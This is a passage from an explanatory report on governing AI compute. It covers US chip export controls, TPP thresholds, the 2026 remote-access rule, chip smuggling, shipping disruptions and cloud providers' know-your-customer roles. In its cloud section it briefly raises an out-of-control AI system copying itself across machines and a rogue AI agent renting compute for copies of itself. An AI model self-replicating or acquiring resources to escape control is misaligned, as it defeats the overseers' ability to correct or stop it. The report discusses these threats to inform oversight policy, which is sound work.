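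The third property is that compute is quantifiable. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated from public information that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) adds that these chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The fact that outsiders could produce such an estimate lends some support to Sastry and colleagues' argument. But most companies do not disclose their exact chip sales, and Epoch AI does not explicitly model the number of chips smuggled into China, so the estimate is weakest for the chips that a regulator would most want to find.

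The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Fabrication and ownership have both become more concentrated since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Design is the exception, because Google and Amazon now have their own chips. This matters less for oversight than it otherwise would, since TSMC makes those chips too.

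Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have limits, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips and some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute. They also warn that close monitoring could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. They therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They disagreed about which of the measures they discuss would be desirable.

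### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Because an ordinary export ban would have missed chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

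US law can restrict the sale of a chip between two foreign companies, even if the chip never passes through the United States. The law can apply if the chip is a direct product of certain American software or technology, or if the factory's essential equipment is such a product. For example, if a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver the chip because it relies on American machines.

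The United States has power over TSMC because the company would suffer badly if it lost American equipment, software and customers, although US officials cannot directly stop production at a factory in Taiwan. With ASML, the United States has also relied on the Dutch government, which has not allowed exports of extreme ultraviolet machines to China. These are two forms of the legal authority that Farrell and Newman describe, and the second lasts only as long as the ally agrees.

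Under the foreign direct product rule, a company could break US law even by using a Chinese chip in a third country. In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's, risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The controls also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, which have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023. Companies later became unsure whether this requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

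### Measuring a chip's processing power

Export officials need a way to decide which chips are powerful enough to restrict. The 2022 rule combined a limit on processing power with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but much the same processing power for AI, and could legally sell it in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and based its main threshold on total processing performance (TPP):

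TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in the calculation. Multiplying a pair of numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Google's Ironwood chip can perform about 2,300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Agents Squads' *The $121 Billion Question*. Its TPP is therefore

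2,300 × 16 = 36,800

Google gives a speed of 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying this by the bit length gives 36,912, almost the same result. Many chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and the multiplication corrects for this.

The main threshold for restricting a chip is a TPP of 4,800, and Ironwood's is almost eight times that. BIS also applies TPP to groups of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule on remote access applies above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That is equivalent to about 326 Ironwood chips.

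TPP does not account for memory, which is very important for running a finished model. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only 2,368 but very fast memory, so it is more useful than its TPP alone would indicate. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse a licence for China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed. The conditions include third-party laboratory testing of every shipment and strict know-your-customer checks by the recipient to prevent unauthorised remote use.

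These changes of direction partly reflect a disagreement within the Trump administration. According to Fishman, officials such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted tighter controls to slow China's progress in AI, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted China to become "addicted" to American chips. Selling more chips now could give the United States more leverage later, but it would also give China more compute.

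### Making foundries check their customers

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, can be misled about who a chip is for. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a component from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC appeared to have made the component for another Chinese design company, and it stopped deliveries to that customer.

In January 2025 BIS made foundries responsible for checking such orders. A foundry must now presume that any processor made with a sufficiently advanced process is a restricted chip for data centres. It can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer. In some cases it can also do so by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI chip. If another company packages the chip, that company may have to confirm the transistor count.

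This resembles a bank's identity check, though a foundry can verify more. A bank cannot confirm from a payment order what the money is for, but a foundry can tell from the design files and the finished chip roughly how powerful the chip is, whatever the customer claims. It cannot tell from them who will eventually use the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, left designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the location of a designer's parent company can also matter, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the stricter treatment just by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere.

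### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to turn these controls into a global system through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to American AI chips, and adversaries almost none. Most other countries would have needed licences and faced national limits on the amount of compute they could import. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that are needed to run it.

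Companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports.

The rescission took another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still part of the federal regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Congress had the right to review. In February 2026 BIS sent a replacement to the White House for approval, then withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced,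 on 19 November 2026.

BIS kept some of the wider controls, including the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also introduced licence requirements for five more countries where it saw a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

The United States' control over the supply chain did not change during this period, but its policy was unsettled, and companies had to guess which parts of a rule still formally in effect would matter. Farrell and Newman's condition that a state needs domestic institutions able to act also applies here.

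The controls have nevertheless limited China's access to compute. Rhodium Group reports that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly called the compute shortage a core constraint. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's production of AI chips was only 1% to 4% of US production in 2025. China was already behind in chipmaking before 2022, so neither finding shows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

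### Outages, stolen designs and compromised firmware

The reliance on a few plants and toolmakers is well documented, and so are short outages. In August 2018 a computer virus spread through several TSMC factories after staff installed software for a new machine without properly scanning it. Most of the affected equipment was working again within two days, but TSMC initially expected to lose about 3% of its revenue for the quarter. The company said nobody had targeted it. In April 2024 a strong earthquake interrupted production in Taiwan, and TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours.

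A blockade, a war or the loss of ASML's factory could stop production for much longer. If the factory were lost, existing ASML machines would keep working while they had spare parts and maintenance. None of these events has happened, and if one did, most AI services would not stop at once, because data centres would still have their chips. The shortage would affect new projects first, then anyone who needed replacement chips.

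Thieves have also stolen chip designs. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had spent more than two years inside the chipmaker NXP's network and had taken design information. In 2022 a criminal group stole confidential data from Nvidia, including certificates that identify software as Nvidia's, which other criminals used to make malware look genuine. Neither company reported that the thieves had altered any chips.

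Secretly altering a design would be more dangerous, because TSMC might then manufacture the same hidden weakness thousands of times. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan used a test chip they had designed to show that someone at a factory could add a back door that is very hard to find. No one has publicly confirmed a case of this in a commercial AI chip. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

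Firmware is the basic software that controls a piece of hardware. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in widely used server-management firmware to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Someone who controls this firmware may be able to take over or disable the server, even if its operating system is secure. No comparable attack on the firmware of the AI chips inside servers is publicly known, but the possibility remains a concern. Such an attack would matter for oversight as well as security, because some proposals for checking a chip's location depend on that firmware.

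## Shipping, ports and the diversion of chips in transit

AI servers made in Taiwan usually travel by air because they are worth far more per kilogram than most freight. Ships bring the natural gas that Taiwan burns for electricity and much of the helium that chip factories use. All this cargo passes through a few busy places, and the companies and customs offices that handle it keep records of where it goes.

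### Where freight concentrates

Geography creates some of these places. Ships can leave the Persian Gulf only through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Just before war broke out there in 2026, the strait carried 38% of the world's seaborne crude oil and 19% of its liquefied natural gas (LNG), but only 3% of container cargo, according to *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026), a report by the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD. The Suez Canal matters much more for containers, carrying about 22% of seaborne container trade in 2023, before attacks in the Red Sea drove many ships away.

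Ships can avoid Suez by sailing around Africa, which adds a week or more. Pipelines across Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can take some of the oil that would otherwise go through Hormuz, but Qatar can export its LNG only through the strait.

Container traffic is concentrated in a few big ports because the largest ships need deep water and enormous cranes. Shipping lines unload these ships there and distribute the cargo in smaller vessels. Even so, Shanghai, the busiest container port, handles only about 5% of the containers that pass through the world's ports. Air freight companies build hubs deliberately. FedEx, for example, flies parcels to Memphis, sorts them and flies them out again. Aircraft carry less than 1% of world trade by weight but about a third by value.

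Shared software creates hubs that are harder to see than physical ones. More than 100 countries and territories use ASYCUDA, a customs program that UNCTAD supplies. Each runs its own copy, so an outage in one country would not necessarily affect the others, but a flaw in the program could affect many of them. In Nagoya, Japan's busiest port, the container terminals share one system for managing their operations. Criminals disabled it with ransomware in July 2023, and container handling stopped for more than two days.

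### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

An average of 129 ships a day passed through Hormuz in February 2026. By early March, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, this had fallen to four. Although attacks were few, they also raised insurance costs for other ships. Insuring a $100 million tanker against war normally cost about $250,000 a voyage, and UNCTAD calculated that this would rise to $1 million if premiums quadrupled. Within about a week, the cost of shipping crude oil had risen by 54%, and by 9 March oil prices were up 27% and European gas prices 74%.

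The Strait of Hormuz was still far from normal in December. *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 33 attacks on merchant ships in November. Its 6% figure counts only crossings by ships that broadcast their position. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reports that Gulf producers were still exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off. One estimate in early December put oil flows at 10 to 12 million barrels a day, roughly half the 2024 level of about 20 million. Transponder data alone therefore greatly understated how much oil was passing through the strait.

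Iran also lost some of its advantage. Its own tankers kept sailing at first, but by December US forces were enforcing a blockade to stop its crude exports.

Gas shipments fell more than oil shipments. Early data in UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026) show a 95% drop in natural gas exports. In 2024, 83% of the LNG that passed through the strait went to Asia. Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported gas. Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage* warned that shortages of LNG and aluminium could also affect chipmakers and data centres.

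The best-documented link to chipmaking is helium, which factories use to cool silicon wafers. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of LNG. When tankers can't leave and its LNG storage tanks fill up, the gas plants have to shut down, and helium production stops. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Scientific American that the world had lost 30% of its capacity but had recently had about 15% more supply than it needed, so the net shortage was around 15%.

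Pyziur and Sawoski's *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (2026) reports that helium prices had begun to double by late March. heise online's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz* cites industry experts who said the shortage was affecting chip supply chains. Forecasters still expected little harm to chip production. Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (2026) argues that chipmakers' supply managers had always reacted quickly to shortages. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) saw no immediate threat to production or to the AI investment boom. Both forecasts date from the first two months of a disruption that has now lasted nine, so they are weak evidence about its later effects.

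World trade has stagnated but not collapsed. UNCTAD's *Global maritime trade set to stall in 2026 amid shipping disruptions* (2026) attributes the stagnation to blocked routes and wider uncertainty over trade. According to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026), the Red Sea, the Black Sea and the Panama Canal were under pressure at the same time as Hormuz, and UNCTAD forecasts no growth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027. Most goods can take another route at a higher price, so a blocked strait does the most damage to the few that cannot.

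### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017, malicious software later called NotPetya disabled most of the computers at the Danish company Maersk within a few hours. Maersk was the world's largest container line, with about a sixth of global capacity. NotPetya scrambled the computers' data and looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back.

Maersk's ships could still sail, but 17 of the 76 terminals run by its port subsidiary were badly disrupted. Staff could not tell what was in the containers or who should collect them, and lorries queued outside closed gates. The main booking website was also down, so employees took orders by phone, private email and WhatsApp.

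Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. By improvising, Maersk kept the drop in volume to about 20% during that time. Some repair work continued for nearly two months. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House estimated the damage to all victims at about $10 billion.

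The United States and Britain attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, which was targeting Ukraine. The attackers had tampered with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to file their taxes. According to Andy Greenberg's reconstruction of the attack in Wired, Maersk had this program on a single computer in its Odesa office. From there NotPetya spread automatically through the company's worldwide network, since it had no means of distinguishing Ukrainian targets from others.

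Recovery nearly failed because of a common-mode failure. Maersk kept identical copies of its directory of users and their access rights on about 150 servers. This protected it against the loss of any one server, but NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect. Employees had to carry its data to England by hand. A single copy kept off the network would have been a much better safeguard than the 150 copies.

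People built and released NotPetya without AI. The evidence that AI systems could disrupt freight is thinner than the evidence for finance or cloud computing. Financial authorities have issued warnings based on tests of AI models against simulated company networks. For freight, the case rests mostly on analogy, because carriers and ports run similar office networks and NotPetya showed how much can stop when one of them fails. The analogy is reasonable, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause such a failure.

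### What shipping records reveal about AI servers

The records that Maersk's terminals depended on are also useful for oversight. Several parties handle an AI server on its way to a data centre, and each knows something different about it.

| Party | What it learns | What it usually cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker or reseller | The buyer, the stated user, the chip model and serial numbers | Whether the buyer keeps the servers |
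| Freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other firms | Collection and delivery addresses, weight, who pays for transport | What is in the crates |
| Customs in the exporting country | The declared goods, their value and the recipient | Whether the declaration is true, unless officers inspect the goods |
| Customs in the importing country | The declared goods and the importer | Where the goods go after they clear customs |

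Nobody in the shipping chain has a complete record of a shipment, unlike SWIFT, which has a record of every message it carries. An investigator has to combine records from companies and agencies in several countries. International customs codes do not help much, because they put AI servers in the same broad category as other computers. US export filings are more specific and include the product's export-control classification, but exporters supply that classification themselves.

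The reseller is in the best position to notice a problem before the chips leave. It can ask whether the buyer has a data centre with enough power and cooling for the order, but it also wants to make the sale.

### Diversion cases and estimates of the total

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. At around $30,000 each, that would be some 5,000 chips. The shipping documents were false, but there was also a financial trail. Prosecutors said the company had received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

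The allegations against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, involve far larger sums, but no court has ruled on them. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspectors. The $12 billion figure in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) is the total value of Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia, and only some of those chips may have gone to China.

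At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found server racks missing the chips they should have held. This suggests that the chips were never installed at that site, but it does not show where they went. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking with customs officers whether imported chips had left the country again, and whether that had been legal.

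Estimates of total smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months in 2025. Analysts have to infer the total from the cases and sales that come to light.

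If the Megaspeed allegations are true, the total is more likely to be in the upper part of the CNAS range. Even at $40,000 per chip, $7.5 billion would buy nearly 190,000 chips, though perhaps over several years. The Hsu case is little help in estimating the total, because it covers only what one group was caught doing.

### Licences for five countries

In November 2026, the United States introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, intended to stop chips from being diverted. It covers transfers within these countries as well as shipments to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the choice of countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

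The older requirement applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and Quartz (2026) gives Malaysia as an example. In practice, it did not cover an independent Malaysian buyer, so the control depended on the seller finding out who the buyer really was and whether it would keep the chips. The new rule requires a licence based on the destination alone, with an exemption for American companies, so officials can question a sale while the seller still has the chips.

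The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a transit hub for chips going to China and would look more closely at data centres. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. It is too early to tell whether the threat has changed much, and Malaysia announced its customs checks before the rule came out.

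Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five countries. Public cases explain some of the choices. The Megaspeed investigation concerns Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, and in November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The government may have intelligence it cannot publish, but in that case outsiders cannot check whether the risk in Brazil is higher than in countries left off the list. Companies and governments can submit comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, although the rule is already in force.

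Bureaucracy Times also raises the question of how much of the problem better enforcement of existing controls could have solved. Hsu's exports were already illegal, as were the shipments Megaspeed is accused of, if they took place. A company willing to lie to a reseller may also lie on a licence application. The new requirement helps most if officials have time to investigate applicants and then check that the chips arrived and stayed.

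The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had few staff for this work. In 2025, CNAS noted that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That August, Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at the agency, and the new rule will add more. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, but BIS still has to process the applications. Chips that could confirm their own location would reduce the need for inspectors to visit. For now, checking whether a server is still in its rack can take a police raid, as it did in Indonesia.

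## Cloud computing and AI model providers

Cloud providers own data centres and rent out the computers in them over the internet, so a company in Beijing can train a model on a server in Malaysia. Few AI developers can afford to build all the computing capacity they need, so most rent at least some of it. A cloud provider deals with a customer for as long as the work lasts, whereas a chip seller's power over a customer mostly ends on delivery.

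In late 2025 the market research firm Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the world cloud market at just under 30%, Microsoft's at about 20% and Google's at 13% to 14%. None of them is close to a near-monopoly, and their combined share is well below Fishman's 90%. But a customer that has stored its data with one provider and written its software for that provider's services may need months to switch. The three are also among the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute.

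### What a cloud provider can see

To bill its customers, a cloud provider needs a name and a means of payment for each, and it records how many chips of which type they used and for how long. It can also measure how busy the chips were and how much data went in and out. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could use such records, most of which they already have, to estimate how much computation a job took and what type of job it was.

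Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total cannot exceed 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, almost 40 times as many. The provider can tell from the invoice alone that the customer did not train such a model on these chips, but not whether the customer was also renting from someone else.

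The type of job is harder to determine. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. When a company runs a finished model for the public, more of the traffic goes to the outside world, and it rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns are only clues, and customers might disguise their work, which Heim and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

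A provider normally does not see the content of its customers' work. Contracts and privacy laws restrict what it may look at, and customers can encrypt much of their data. It may therefore know that a customer is training a large model without knowing whether the model is meant to write software or design proteins. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot currently check what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

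### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Governments already require some private companies to help enforce the law. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let certain people board, and banks do much the same with payments. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers should similarly help regulate the most powerful AI models, in four roles.

As *securers*, providers would protect their customers' models and data from thieves and saboteurs. This is the least controversial role, because customers want it too. As *record keepers*, they would store basic information about who used how much compute. Investigators could then trace a harmful model to the company that trained it, even if nobody suspected the company at the time.

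As *verifiers*, providers would check what customers tell the authorities. If a developer reported a training run below a legal threshold, the provider could compare this with its own count of chip-hours. As *enforcers*, they would refuse compute to a developer without a required licence, or shut down a system that was out of control. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine, like a computer worm.

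Each role requires more trust in the provider than the one before, and the largest providers have conflicts of interest. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so in reporting on these customers they would be reporting on their own investments. Google and Meta also train models in their own data centres, where provider and customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use too, so that a company can't avoid them by claiming it isn't its own customer. But a company's record of its own computing is still self-reporting, and a regulator would need some way to audit it.

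Customers can also move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. They would also limit the scheme to the few customers who use enough compute to train frontier models, which would keep costs down and protect everyone else's privacy.

### Know-your-customer checks for compute

A provider cannot perform any of these roles without knowing who its customer is. In 2023, cloud companies in the United States had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks modeled on those that banks carry out.

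The proposed scheme has four parts. The government would set a threshold, measured in total operations, and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would identify customers that exceeded it, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would hire people with the technical knowledge to run the scheme. The United States would persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

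Egan and Heim argue for regulating cloud access mainly because it can be reversed, unlike a chip shipment. A cloud provider can reduce a customer's compute or shut it off at any time, whereas many small chip shipments can add up to a large computer beyond the exporter's control. Egan and Heim also mention that requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity would make it harder for a rogue AI agent to rent compute for copies of itself, a benefit unrelated to export controls.

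In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and on President Biden's Order 14110. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks, is still in effect, but the proposal has not become a final rule.

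The checks that apply in 2026 come from export controls instead. Since January, Chinese companies that buy chips such as Nvidia's H200 under a US licence have had to screen their cloud customers. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The United States therefore requires some cloud operators in China to check their customers' identities, which it has never generally required of operators at home.

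### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, US export controls did not apply to renting a chip. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced AI chip could legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as the loophole that BIS's new rule closes. Officials suspect that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over missing chips, also sold such access.

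The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Compute is significant if its combined total processing performance (TPP, the US measure of chip power) exceeds 12,000,000. The rule does not regulate the rental contract directly.

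Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells to a data centre in Malaysia that has a large Chinese customer. The server maker needs a licence if it knows about the customer. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so the server maker cannot protect itself by not asking. If the Malaysian operator takes on the Chinese customer only after the servers arrive, the operator may need a licence itself. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers later changes in how the chips are used, even if their current owner had no part in the original export.

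The rule therefore brings back customer checks indirectly. Johnson quotes a passage that requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners. A provider that has only a customer's name and credit card number cannot meet this requirement.

BIS also counts data centres together if they are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two sites, neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if the sites are linked, they reach it together and need a licence. Without this provision, the threshold would do little to constrain large providers, which routinely run many buildings as one system.

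Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could stop them from buying more chips. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

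The rule does not cover servers that stay in the United States, because they are never exported. Chinese companies can therefore still legally use American data centres from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*. This may worry US officials less than the same arrangement in Malaysia, because the United States has jurisdiction over the data centres on its soil and their operators.

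### How much compute 12,000,000 TPP is

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros, but TPP does not include this shortcut. The chip's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

The table compares this with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, each a single rack with 72 chips. The GB300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is based on its 4-bit performance.

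| System | Calculation of TPP | TPP | Number needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one chip | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 NVL72, one rack | 72 × 5,000 × 8 | 2,880,000 | 4.2 |
| GB300 NVL72, one rack | 72 × 15,000 × 4 | 4,320,000 | 2.8 |

The threshold is tiny by the standards of the leading American companies. At about $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million, and their servers would draw roughly one megawatt, less than 0.5% of the capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

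Still, 758 H100s are enough for some purposes. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. H800s have much the same processing power as H100s, so 758 H100s would have needed about five months. This excludes earlier experiments, which can take more compute than the final run. A laboratory that stayed below the threshold could still do useful research and run models for some customers, but it would struggle to keep up with rivals that train on tens of thousands of newer chips.

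TPP measures hardware speed, whereas Egan and Heim proposed a threshold for the total number of operations. A customer that uses 700 H100s for five years performs about four times as many operations as one that uses 10,000 for a month, yet only the second exceeds the TPP limit. A limit on speed has the practical advantage that a provider can check it before the work begins. With a limit on total operations, the provider would have to keep counting and might have to stop a customer halfway through a training run.

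### Effects on Chinese laboratories and objections to the rule

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expects that losing all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast may not be impartial, because laboratories have an interest in how outsiders see their dependence. It also assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS could still grant some licences, and customers below the threshold do not need one.

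Companies began to react before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues relay press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. It is unclear from these reports how much of the reaction was due to the remote-access control, the new licence requirement for those same countries, or the scandal over Megaspeed.

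Industry lawyers object to how the rule treats existing services. Operators had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told genuine data centre operators that, "until further notice", its new guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. In November, BIS made claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". An operator that bought its chips legally and signed a long contract with a Chinese customer now has to get a licence, end the contract or risk losing its supply.

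The definition of linked data centres is also a problem, because almost all of a provider's sites are connected in some way and operators have to decide how much sharing makes them one system. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the definition and the threshold, and suggests that operators consider whether to run the compute that serves customers from the restricted countries separately from their other compute.

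Egan and Heim raised the commercial objection in 2023, when Congress was considering a ban on cloud access. They warned that American cloud companies and chipmakers could lose market share while China built its own capacity or found other suppliers. They preferred to monitor all large customers and cut off particular companies of concern. The new rule applies to every company from the restricted countries, with or without evidence against it. It exempts small customers, so it is not the blanket ban they opposed, but unless BIS grants licences generously, it will in effect be a ban for any Chinese laboratory that wants to train a leading model.

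A provider can comply by dropping its Chinese customers, but it then no longer sees what they are doing. This would strengthen the chokepoint effect for the United States and weaken the panopticon effect. If most of these customers move to Chinese data centres, American officials will know less about the customers' compute use than they could have learned from the providers' records.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

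Cloud providers and computer security companies can also do great damage by accident. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the innermost part of Windows to watch for signs of an intrusion, and an error there can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike often sends the software small files describing new threats, which customers' computers install automatically.

On 19 July 2024, a file from CrowdStrike made the company's program look for a 21st item in a list of 20. The program tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through. The company also sent the file to all its customers at once, rather than first to a small group where the problem could have appeared.

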